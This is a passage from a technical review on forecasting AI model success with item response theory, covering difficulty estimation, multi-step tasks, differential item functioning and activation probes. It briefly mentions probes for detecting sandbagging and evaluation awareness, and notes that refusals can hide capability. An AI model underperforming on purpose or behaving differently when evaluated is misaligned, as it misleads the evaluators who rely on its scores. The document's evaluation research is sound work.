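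Liu and colleagues also checked the line on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from security competitions. They estimated human times from the models' results and compared them with the time the first human solver took. About 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the actual time, but the estimates explained only 45% of the variation in actual times.

In these tests, BRIDGE estimates a task's difficulty from models' results and uses it to predict human time. For an untried task, an evaluator would need to do the reverse and predict difficulty from human time. Reversing BRIDGE's line exaggerates how much difficulty changes with time, because the line was fitted to predict time. The reversed line implies that doubling the time adds 0.85 units of difficulty, while a line fitted to the same data to predict difficulty would give about 0.69.

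An R² of 0.81 would leave considerable uncertainty, because the typical error would be about 44% of the standard deviation in difficulty. If that standard deviation were 2 units, the typical error would be about 0.87 units.

The evaluator also needs to know how long the task would take a person, but nobody can ethically time people building a weapon. One alternative is to ask a language model for an estimate. On Cybench, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 ranked the tasks correctly from their descriptions but consistently overestimated the times. Such overestimates would make tasks look harder than they are, so the forecasts of success would be too low.

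The time a human expert needs may also be a poor measure of a task's difficulty for a model when the task depends mainly on knowledge. An expert might answer a question about a rare laboratory problem in a minute, while a model that lacks the relevant fact fails every time. Liu and colleagues suggest adding information about the knowledge a task requires, but haven't yet tested this.

### From an estimated difficulty to a forecast

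Suppose a short test puts an AI model's ability at 1, and one of these methods puts a task's difficulty at 2, with a standard error of 1 logit. Under the Rasch model, the forecast probability that the AI model succeeds at the task is σ(1 − 2), or 27%.

The 95% range for the difficulty is about 0.04 to 3.96. The chance of success is σ(0.96), or 72%, at the easy end and σ(−2.96), or 5%, at the hard end. The forecast should therefore be 27%, with a range of 5% to 72%. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps between ability and estimated difficulty.

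| Ability minus estimated difficulty | Forecast | If the task is one logit easier | If it is one logit harder | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 73% | 51–98% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 27% | 12–88% |
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 12% | 5–72% |
| −3 | 5% | 12% | 2% | 1–26% |

Testing the model on more items hardly narrows the range. If the standard error is 1 for difficulty and 0.3 for ability, the combined standard error is √(1² + 0.3²), or 1.04, and the range in the example becomes 5–74%. Reducing the error in ability to 0.1 would take about nine times as many items and narrow the range only to 5–73%. Halving the error in difficulty would narrow it to about 12–50%.

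Uncertainty about difficulty also raises the expected success rate on very hard tasks. In the bottom row, the best estimate of difficulty gives a forecast of 4.7%, while averaging over all plausible difficulties gives about 7%. The average is higher because the task might be much easier than it looks, but the chance of success can't fall below zero if it is harder. An evaluator who uses only the best estimate will slightly understate the risk.

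These errors matter less for a forecast of the average score on many tasks, because independent errors mostly cancel out. Adding more tasks doesn't cancel out a shared error, such as the underestimates in the Brazilian study. Safety decisions often depend on a few critical tasks, so averaging helps them little.

### Tasks with many steps

An evaluator might try to predict a model's chance of completing a long task by dividing it into steps, estimating the chance of success on each, and multiplying the estimates. If a task has ten independent steps and the model succeeds at each 95% of the time, its chance of completing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

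Small errors in estimating each step's difficulty compound across the task. If every step is one logit harder than estimated, the success rate per step falls from 95% to 87%, and the chance of completing the task falls to 26%. If every step is one logit easier, the chance rises to 83%.

Retries change the answer even more. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps half the time has about a 0.1% chance of completing all ten without retries. If it can try each step up to five times, its chance rises to 73%. This assumes that the model notices each failure and that a failure does no lasting damage. A coding agent can often rerun a failed program, but an attacker who triggers an alarm may not get another chance.

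Steps also fail for shared reasons. Suppose a model has a 95% success rate on each of ten steps because it misunderstands a tool in 5% of runs and fails every step in those runs. Its chance of completing all ten steps is 95%, instead of the 60% it would be if the steps failed independently. But a shared cause makes retries less useful. If a model fails half the time because it lacks a necessary fact, it will still lack that fact on another four attempts.

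The number of steps in a task can be a misleading guide to its difficulty. On AISI's cyber ranges, Claude Mythos Preview had a 60% success rate on the 32-step corporate network but only 30% on the seven-step industrial system. If all steps were independent and equally hard, the 60% rate would imply 98.4% per step and an 89% chance of completing the industrial system. The industrial system's steps were probably harder, and a forecaster would have needed to know that in advance.

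The alternative is to treat the whole task as one item. ADeLe does this with its volume scale, which accounts for ten easy sums in one question being harder to get entirely right than one. BRIDGE uses the total time a human needs for the task.

The two approaches can give very different forecasts for longer tasks. If a model has a 60% chance of completing one task, and a similar task takes eight times as long, multiplying the chances for eight independent steps gives 0.6⁸, or about 2%. If each doubling in time instead adds 0.69 units of difficulty and the discrimination is 1, the forecast is about 16%. For a hazardous task, that gap could determine whether evaluators dismiss a risk or investigate it.

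### Evidence on hazardous tasks

None of the three methods has passed a test on hazardous tasks that no model had attempted. ADeLe's items are text questions with answers that a program can check. Some cover chemistry, such as predicting the products of reactions, but none test weapons development, cyberattacks or autonomous operation. Zhou and colleagues dropped 0.9% of their items because GPT-4o gave no usable rating, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged the item. Such filters could block many more ratings on a set of hazardous tasks.

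Truong and colleagues used AIR-Bench among other datasets, but its items test whether a model responds safely, not whether it could carry out the harmful task.

BRIDGE comes closest to this problem because it uses Cybench, which tests real hacking skills. But Liu and colleagues left out all the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates for them would have been unreliable. Those tasks are the most like a dangerous capability that models do not yet have.

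The difficulty of the hardest tasks is uncertain even after models have attempted them. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits a Rasch model to results from 250 defensive security tasks, with four attempts by every agent at each task. It estimates that the strongest agent has less than a 50% chance of solving each of 66 tasks, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78 tasks.

Researchers could test all three methods directly on cyber tasks, because these can be run safely in simulated networks. The researchers would need to publish their difficulty estimates before any model attempted the tasks, keep the tasks that every model failed, and compare the estimates with the results.

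## Test items that work differently for different models

Item response theory assumes that a test item has the same difficulty for every AI model. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one developer's models than for equally able models from another developer. Psychometricians developed methods for finding DIF in tests for people.

### What counts as DIF

An item is free of DIF if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of success, whichever group they belong to:

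P(success | θ, group) = P(success | θ)

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the methods, add two terms to the 2PL to describe departures from this rule. If a and b are the item's discrimination and difficulty in a reference group, the log-odds of success in another group are

a(θ − b) + δ + γθ

If δ is the only nonzero extra term, the DIF is uniform, meaning the item is easier or harder for the group by the same number of logits at every ability. A δ of −1 cuts a 50% chance of success to 27% and an 88% chance to 73%.

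If γ isn't zero, the DIF is non-uniform and the gap between the groups changes with ability. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for both groups, but a discrimination of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. At θ = 1, their chances of success are 73% and 88%. At θ = −1, they are 27% and 12%, so the first group now does better.

A gap in average scores doesn't by itself show differential item functioning (DIF), because one group may be more able, a difference psychometricians call "impact". In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), a study using 201 Japanese riddles, reasoning models solved 19% and other models 9%, an odds ratio of 2.29. The study didn't match models on ability, so reasoning models may just be better at riddles. To find DIF, researchers have to match the groups on ability first, or "compare the comparable", as Dorans and Holland put it in *DIF Detection and Description*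 (1992).

An item can show differential item functioning (DIF) without being biased. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) searched 42,180 items from American school tests for words that predicted DIF. Many of those words belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose and on which groups of pupils differed.

### Detecting DIF step by step

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to test items a method that statisticians had first used in studies of disease. The evaluator sorts the test-takers into bands of similar ability, counts passes and failures on one item in each band, and combines the bands into a single odds ratio. Here is an invented example with 20 models from each of two developers:

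| Ability band | Developer A: pass | Developer A: fail | Developer B: pass | Developer B: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Upper | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

Developer A's and Developer B's models each pass the item 10 times out of 20, so the raw scores show no difference. But most of B's models are in the upper band, so they should have passed more often than A's. Within each band, A's models pass more often than B's, by 40% to 20% in the lower band and 80% to 60% in the upper band.

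For each band, the evaluator multiplies A's passes by B's failures and divides by the number of models in the band. The sum of these values goes on top of the fraction, and the same sum with A's failures and B's passes goes underneath:

(6 × 4/20 + 4 × 6/20) ÷ (9 × 1/20 + 1 × 9/20) = 2.4 ÷ 0.9 = 2.67

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The natural logarithm of 2.67 is 0.98, so the item appears about one logit harder for B's models than for equally able models from A. But with only 40 models, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 15, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

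The Mantel–Haenszel method works best for uniform DIF, because it averages over the bands. Logistic regression can find both kinds. The evaluator fits

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

where G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β₂ is clearly different from zero and β₃ is not, the DIF is uniform. A clear β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF.

Evaluators can also fit an IRT model twice, once with the same item properties for both groups and once with a separate difficulty for each group on the item being tested. The second version always fits at least as well, so they flag the item only if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% cutoff for one extra parameter.

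### The need for anchor items

All of these methods compare models of equal ability, but they estimate ability from items that may themselves have DIF. The evaluator therefore has to assume that some items, called anchors, work the same way for every group.

Wallin and Huang show that using a biased item as the anchor distorts the estimates for the other items. Suppose a group finds the last two of five Rasch items easier than it should, with shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If the evaluator uses the fifth item as the anchor, the shifts become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8. The first three items now look biased, while the fifth, which is the most biased, does not. Both versions fit the answers equally well, so the evaluator can't tell which is right by collecting more answers to these items.

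One solution is to choose the version in which the median shift is zero. This gives the right answer here because three of the five items are sound. It fails if most items have shifted in the same direction, which could easily happen on a test of mainly hazardous items that some models refuse.

### Groups of AI models

For AI models, the groups can come from who built a model, how the developer trained it, or how the evaluator runs it:

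- Developer: Claude models' relative strength on agent tasks would appear as DIF if an evaluator scored agent tasks and mathematics on one ability scale.
- Language: a translation can make one question ambiguous and leave the next unchanged.
- Reasoning mode: long reasoning should help more with a calculation than with recalling a fact.
- Tool access: a search tool makes some knowledge questions much easier but may do little for a design problem.
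- Safety training: a model that has learned to refuse will fail items that look dangerous.

Unlike a person, one AI model can appear in both groups, for example with and without tools.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between developers on HarmBench, where a model passes by refusing a harmful request. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 items. Testing that many items at the 5% level would produce about 20 false alarms, so they simulated 5,000 sets of answers without DIF and set a cutoff that only 5% of the sets exceeded on even one item. With this cutoff, the Mantel–Haenszel method still flagged 13 items, and logistic regression flagged 17.

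Most of these flags disappeared when the researchers matched models on a separate ability for each of HarmBench's three request types: direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Mantel–Haenszel then flagged one item and logistic regression two. Much of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from treating several abilities as one. Poor matching may also have contributed, since the one-ability 2PL predicted held-out answers much worse than the simpler Rasch model did.

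When the researchers matched models by subject instead, Mantel–Haenszel still flagged two cybercrime items and logistic regression flagged four. Stewart and colleagues warn that narrow matching can also hide real differences between developers, because those differences then become part of the ability estimate.

Their comparison of closed and open-weight models illustrates impact without DIF. Closed models averaged 78% and open-weight models 51%, but neither method flagged any items.

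### Refusals

An evaluator who scores refusals as failures makes an item harder for the models that refuse it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models biosecurity tasks to complete as agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at a task about evading the checks on synthetic DNA orders. On a task about programming a laboratory robot, only GPT-5.4 refused any attempts. An evaluator therefore could not use these models' success on the robot task to predict their scores on the DNA task.

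Partial refusal produces non-uniform DIF. Suppose a model refuses at random on half of its attempts, which halves its chance of success. If its ability equals the item's difficulty, the chance falls from 50% to 25%, a drop of 1.1 logits. If its ability is two logits higher, the chance falls from 88% to 44%, a drop of 2.2 logits. The drop is larger for more capable models, so a correction that subtracts the same amount from every model would be too small for the most capable ones.

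A model's group may also depend on how an evaluator accesses it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusals by the model itself from those caused by a provider's filter. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biology prompts, counts both as refusals. That makes sense for measuring what users experience, but an item could then show differential item functioning (DIF) between two deployments of the same model if only one provider filters its answers.

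### Leaked questions

Questions that some models saw in training also show differential item functioning (DIF). One way to check for this is to compare models trained before and after a question was published, but few suitable models exist. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) found that in one dataset of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough for a clean comparison.

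The researchers instead compared each model's success on the original questions with its success on paraphrases, which keeps ability constant. But paraphrasing can itself change the difficulty. Even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the HellaSwag paraphrases, so the researchers subtracted a clean model's gap from each model's gap.

The method was checked on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Training on leaked questions widened the gap by an average of 19 points, while training on legitimate practice data had almost no effect. The method missed models that had trained on the paraphrases, but a comparison with newly written questions detected them.

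Rankings of 47 public models on the original questions and on the paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, which suggests that most models benefited from leaks by similar amounts. This is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for safety thresholds, which depend on the scores themselves. The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, are several generations old.

### Missing training data

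Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data. Suppose a model trained this way has an ability of 1 on a mixed science test but performs on virology items like a model with an ability of −1. Its chance of passing a virology item with a difficulty of 0 is 27%, compared with 73% for other models with the same overall ability. Every other virology item would also be harder for this model than its overall ability suggests.

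This DIF reflects a real lack of capability, so an evaluator who removed the flagged items would discard the evidence that the filtering had worked. If refusals caused the same pattern, the model could be much more capable than its answers suggest. DIF statistics can't distinguish the two cases, so an evaluator has to read the transcripts for refusals or run a low-refusal version of the model.

### DIF between languages

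*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested about 100 open-weight models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on translated versions of the same items. The items came from MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and from a set of 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. The researchers fitted a Rasch model in each language. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was easier or harder in the other languages than in English.

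| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tested items flagged | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Mean size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

These shifts are large by the standards of human testing. The Educational Testing Service, a major American test developer, classes a statistically clear shift of 0.64 logits or more as moderate to large, according to Winsteps' *DIF*, a help page for Rasch software. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem in English, its chance falls to 24% on a translation that is 1.14 logits harder and to 18% on one that is 1.50 logits harder.

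The percentages cover only the items the researchers tested for DIF. The 63 anchors in MGSM were the most stable items, so if none of them had DIF, the flagged share of the whole set would be about 36%. Swahili also accounts for much of the MMLU result. Without it, the average flagged share would be 24% and the mean shift 1.27 logits. Estimation error also inflates the mean shifts, because the study averages the size of each item's shift and ignores its direction, so random errors don't cancel out.

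An evaluator shouldn't assume that item difficulties estimated in English apply to a translated test. The items whose difficulty changes vary by language, so adding a fixed correction for each language wouldn't solve the problem.

### Why a short test is more exposed

A model with an ability of 0 should pass half the items on a Rasch test where every item has a difficulty of 0. If the test has ten items and one is 1.5 logits harder for this model, the expected number of passes falls from 5 to 4.68 and the ability estimate falls to −0.13. On a 500-item test, one such item lowers the estimate by only 0.003. The table shows the same calculation for items that the model always refuses.

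| Problem | Error with 10 items | Error with 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| One item is 1.5 logits harder | −0.13 | −0.003 |
| The model refuses one item | −0.20 | −0.004 |
| The model refuses three items | −0.62 | −0.012 |
| The model refuses 30% of the items | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.63 | 0.09 |

One shifted item matters little even on the short test, where its effect is about a fifth of the standard error. Three refusals matter more because they would cut the forecast for another task of difficulty 0 from 50% to 35%.

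A longer test doesn't help if the same share of its items is affected. With 30% refusals, the 500-item test gives the same wrong estimate as the ten-item test, but with a much smaller error bar. In a short test, a few unlucky item choices can also make the affected share much larger than in the full item bank.

Choosing items by their discrimination can make this worse. If the shifted item has a discrimination of 2 and the other nine have a discrimination of 1, the error more than doubles, from −0.13 to −0.28.

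### Remedies and their limits

Evaluators can estimate ability from anchor items alone. To find anchors, they usually start with all the items, drop those with apparent DIF, estimate ability again and repeat until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang point out that the final set may still be wrong, because each round relies on the anchors from the round before.

Evaluators can also keep a flagged item but give it a separate difficulty for each group. The item still helps rank models within a group but contributes much less to comparisons between groups. Removing the item is simpler but narrows what the test covers. If the flagged items are the hazardous ones, removing them could leave a test of general science.

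All of these remedies need enough models in each group. With 11 models, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about 0.6 logits even in the best case, nearly as large as a shift the Educational Testing Service would call moderate to large. In the Mantel–Haenszel example, an evaluator would need about 250 models, instead of 40, for an 80% chance of detecting a one-logit shift on a single item.

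Some of the models counted in these studies are not independent of each other. The 11 Anthropic models in the HarmBench study include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, once with extended thinking and once without. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) started with 1,000 models from a public leaderboard and found only 869 distinct versions, covering 50 combinations of model family and size.

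Researchers can also look for unusual patterns without naming groups in advance. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places 1,348 models and the items of BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, on a shared map. A model is closer to an item if it does better on that item than its overall ability and the item's difficulty would suggest. Two models differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, yet one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logic puzzles. Making such a map still requires results from many models, and the map doesn't explain why a model is close to some items and far from others.

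When evaluators can switch a condition on and off, such as a safeguard, they can get around the shortage of models by running one model many times. With 100 attempts at an item with the safeguard, 100 without it, and a success rate near 50%, a gap of about 14 percentage points would be clear. This doesn't work for differences in developer or training data, which evaluators can't switch off. When a new developer has only one model, no DIF test can separate the developer's effect on an item from the model's own peculiarities.

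## Using a model's internal activations to predict its success

An activation probe gives evidence about one model on one question, whereas a latent-ability model uses estimates of the model's general ability and the question's general difficulty. The probe also works before the model answers, so an evaluator could in principle give a model the instructions for a hazardous task, record its activations and stop it before it does anything. How useful this is depends on whether a probe trained on safe questions still works on other tasks.

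### How to build an activation probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In many open models the list has several thousand numbers. Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and label each response right or wrong.
2. For each question, record the activation at one layer and one token position, usually at the end of the prompt. By then the model has processed the whole question but written nothing.
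3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations for right answers from those for wrong answers.
4. Repeat this for other layers and keep the layer that works best on questions set aside for the purpose.
5. Test the finished probe on new questions.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest linear classifiers. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right (μ_true) and for those it got wrong (μ_false). The difference between the averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, is a direction in the space of activations. A new activation h gets the score

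score = (h − μ) · w ÷ ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 2) for right answers and (1, 0) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 2) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with the activation (3, 1) scores (1 × 2 + 0 × 2) ÷ 2.83, or 0.71. The score is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer.

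In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) instead used logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the labels. They penalised large weights because a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit noise in a few hundred questions. They then rescaled the outputs on held-out questions so the scores could serve as probabilities.

Training a probe takes little compute once the activations have been collected. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Getting the activations is harder, because an evaluator needs the model's weights or a tool from the developer that returns activations. Commercial interfaces normally return only text and sometimes token probabilities. Researchers also train probes for purposes other than predicting success, such as detecting sandbagging or a model's awareness that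 it is being evaluated.

### Predicting factual answers

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model's probe on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and then applied it without retraining to five other datasets. Three asked for facts: the country a city is in, a well-known person's birth year, and the winner of an Olympic event. The other two were simple sums and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

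The researchers compared the probe with two alternatives. One was a classifier that saw only a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question's text. The other was the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. The table shows AUROCs averaged across the six models.

| Test questions | Activation probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training distribution) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
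| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, a classifier using the text of the question predicted success slightly better than a probe using the model's activations. The probe did better on most of the other datasets, probably because the text classifier had learned which trivia topics a model was weak on, and that didn't help with cities or sums. There were exceptions for individual models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence predicted its success on sums better than its probe did (AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84).

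The probe barely beat guessing on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.56. Suppose the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.84, a score one standard deviation above the midpoint between the curves raises a 50% forecast of a right answer to about 80%. At 0.56, the same score raises it only to about 55%.

Training the probe on more trivia questions didn't improve its predictions on GSM8K, which stayed near chance. On factual questions, about 160 labelled examples were enough for a reasonably good probe, and 2,560 matched the results from more than 48,000. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did predict success on new GSM8K problems, so the activations contain some information about success in mathematics that a probe trained on trivia doesn't detect.

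### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kinds of problem, so their results provide little evidence about how well the probes transfer to other kinds. They studied small Qwen models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings. Their baselines used question length and TF-IDF, which represents a text by its most distinctive words. They also tried a small neural network in place of the linear probe.

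For mathematics, the table gives AUROCs averaged over three benchmarks. The Qwen models answered each problem once, while GPT-OSS-20B answered five times and its most common answer was taken as final.

| Model | Success rate | Linear probe | Neural network | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
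| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe usually beat both text baselines, although question length predicted success better for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B on medium reasoning to 0.91 for a small Qwen coding model that rarely succeeded.

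The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, but the exact size of the drop is unreliable. One of the three benchmarks, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. With high reasoning the model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC there depends on how the probe ranked the two problems the model failed. The neural network's recovery to 0.76 is uncertain for the same reason.

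Better evidence comes from a test in which the probe predicted the model's success rate on each of 2,975 other competition problems. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates fell from 0.58 with low reasoning to 0.40 with high reasoning, and the neural network did even worse. Some of this decline may come from the labels, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated each success rate from only five attempts, too few to distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 98%.

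The same activations predicted how difficult students had found these problems with a correlation of about 0.83 at every reasoning setting, even though they predicted the model's own success less well as it reasoned longer. One likely reason is that success after long reasoning depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken when the probe makes its prediction. Current frontier models reason at length, so probing their activations before they answer is probably less informative than it was for the small models in these studies.

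### Readings taken during a long task

An evaluator can also measure activations while an agent is working. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded the activations of two open models as they fixed software bugs. Linear probes on these activations predicted whether the current version of the program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. They also predicted the results of later edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. The probes transferred between two benchmarks without retraining, though both benchmarks consist of bugs in real software.

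*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses runs from the same collection to test whether such probes detect a failing run or just a hard task. Suppose an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A forecaster who gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task have the same forecast.

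One study collected ten attempts by each of two models at each of 500 tasks, then trained probes on activations from the first ten turns to predict whether a run would succeed. When comparing only attempts by the same model at the same task, the probes had an average AUROC of about 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. Across all runs of one model, three simple measures of the run's length up to that point predicted success better than the best activation probe, by 0.03 to 0.09 AUROC.

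This matters more for deciding when to stop a run than for forecasting a capability. A forecaster wants to know how often the model will succeed at a task, so a signal that separates easy tasks from hard ones is useful. But the activations add nothing if simpler measures supply the same signal.

### How much activations add to other information

On familiar kinds of question, activations seem to add only a little to what an evaluator can learn without them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness from token probabilities and features of the question with an AUROC of 0.68, and adding activations raised this by about 0.05. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that using activations improved on the best baseline by about three percentage points or less, and did 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure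 subjects. It points out that correctness depends on whether an answer matches the world, which a model need not represent internally.

Small gains like these can also be false. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on image-recognition models, using artificial labels that depended only on the model's confidence. Other internal signals could not add any information about these labels, but small neural-network probes still appeared to improve in 308 of 600 comparisons when given those signals.

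The false gains came from a software setting that stopped training according to accuracy instead of the quality of the probabilities. They disappeared after the researchers changed the setting, but the corrected comparison also missed a weak real signal in all 40 trials. Linear probes produced no false gains. A reported improvement of a few points therefore needs to be checked against data in which no improvement is possible, and failing to find an improvement doesn't prove that the activations are useless.

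### Following one model through training

Developers could use probes to monitor a model during training, when they test many saved versions (checkpoints) of it. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, mainly with the open model OLMo3-7B on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A linear probe had an average AUROC of only 0.58, while a small transformer that read the activations from all layers reached 0.79.

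The transformer probe also worked on checkpoints later than the one it was trained on. A probe trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Using the probe cut the time for an evaluation from about 47 minutes to three, because the model no longer had to write out its answers. For a version of the model that reasons at length, the evaluation ran about 230 times faster. These savings don't account for collecting the labels and training the probe.

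However, the probe was much worse at detecting a change in the model's overall ability. The researchers damaged one checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, which cut its average score from 50% to 29%. The probe predicted a fall from 52% to 46%. Its AUROC on the damaged model was still 0.76, so it ranked the questions well even though it overestimated the score. The probe had apparently learned much more about which questions are hard than about how capable the model was.

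### Choosing test items from internal representations

Activations can also help evaluators choose the items for a short test. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RepCore, a method for doing this when only a few models have taken the full benchmark. Ten "source" models answer the whole benchmark, and the researchers record each model's final-layer activation at the end of each answer. A neural network trained to predict whether an answer is correct compresses each activation to 32 numbers.

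The method averages these numbers over the source models to give each item a position on a shared map. It then divides the map into clusters and picks the most central item from each. A new model answers only those items, and a regression predicts its score on the rest from which ones it got right, so evaluators don't need access to the new model's activations.

To measure how much the activations contributed, the researchers replaced the map with one built from the source models' right and wrong answers and kept everything else the same. With 30 items, using the activations raised the average rank correlation with the full results across five benchmarks from 0.850 to 0.868, and the average error fell from 5.5 percentage points to 4.9.

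The benefit was greatest when data was scarce. With only five source models, RepCore's rank correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.82 for tinyBenchmarks, the earlier IRT-based method. With ten source models and 200 items, RepCore, tinyBenchmarks and random selection all had correlations of about 0.97 and errors of 2.1 to 2.3 points. When the source models came from the 30 oldest models and the test models were newer, RepCore ranked the new models slightly better than tinyBenchmarks did but predicted their scores no better.

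RepCore could suit a new test of hazardous capabilities, since few models will have taken the test. But RepCore needs varied source models. The rank correlation fell to 0.80 with only weak source models and to 0.78 with only strong ones, and using only strong ones also raised the error to 9.2 points. Outside evaluators can usually record activations only from open-weight models, so they have less variety to choose from.

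### Adding a probe to a latent-ability model

A probe's reading could enter an IRT model as an extra term in the log-odds of success:

log-odds = a(θ − b) + λz

Here z is how many standard deviations the probe's reading for this model and item is above or below the reading expected from the model's ability and the item's difficulty. Much of what a probe detects is difficulty, so subtracting the expected reading keeps the formula from counting difficulty twice. Evaluators would estimate λ, the weight given to z, from past results, and a λ of zero would mean the probe adds nothing to the prediction.

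For a model with ability 1 and an item with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, the forecast without a probe is 27%. If λ is 0.8, a probe reading one standard deviation above expectation raises the forecast to 45%, and a reading one standard deviation below lowers it to 14%. The probe term resembles the shift δ that represents DIF, but it can apply to a single model instead of a group.

Evaluators could also use probe readings as prior information about θ. They would start from an estimate of a new model's ability based on its readings, instead of assuming that the model is probably average. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

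Suppose the average reading over many unanswered questions suggests an ability of 2, and such estimates have had a standard error of 0.5 in the past. The model then takes 16 well-matched Rasch items, which give an estimate of 1, also with a standard error of 0.5. Bayes' rule weights each source by 1 divided by its squared standard error, which is 4 for both:

updated θ = (4 × 2 + 4 × 1) ÷ (4 + 4) = 1.5

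The new standard error is 1 ÷ √8, or 0.35. The usual prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, has a weight of only 1 and gives a different result:

| Prior | Ability after the test | Standard error | Forecast for a task of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the calibration set | 0.8 | 0.45 | 23% |
| Probe reading | 1.5 | 0.35 | 38% |

The probe's prior has three more units of weight than the usual one, equivalent to the information from 12 more test items. But a misleading reading would shift the estimate just as strongly. If the probe had indicated an ability of 0, the updated estimate would be 0.5 and the forecast 18%, with the same small standard error.

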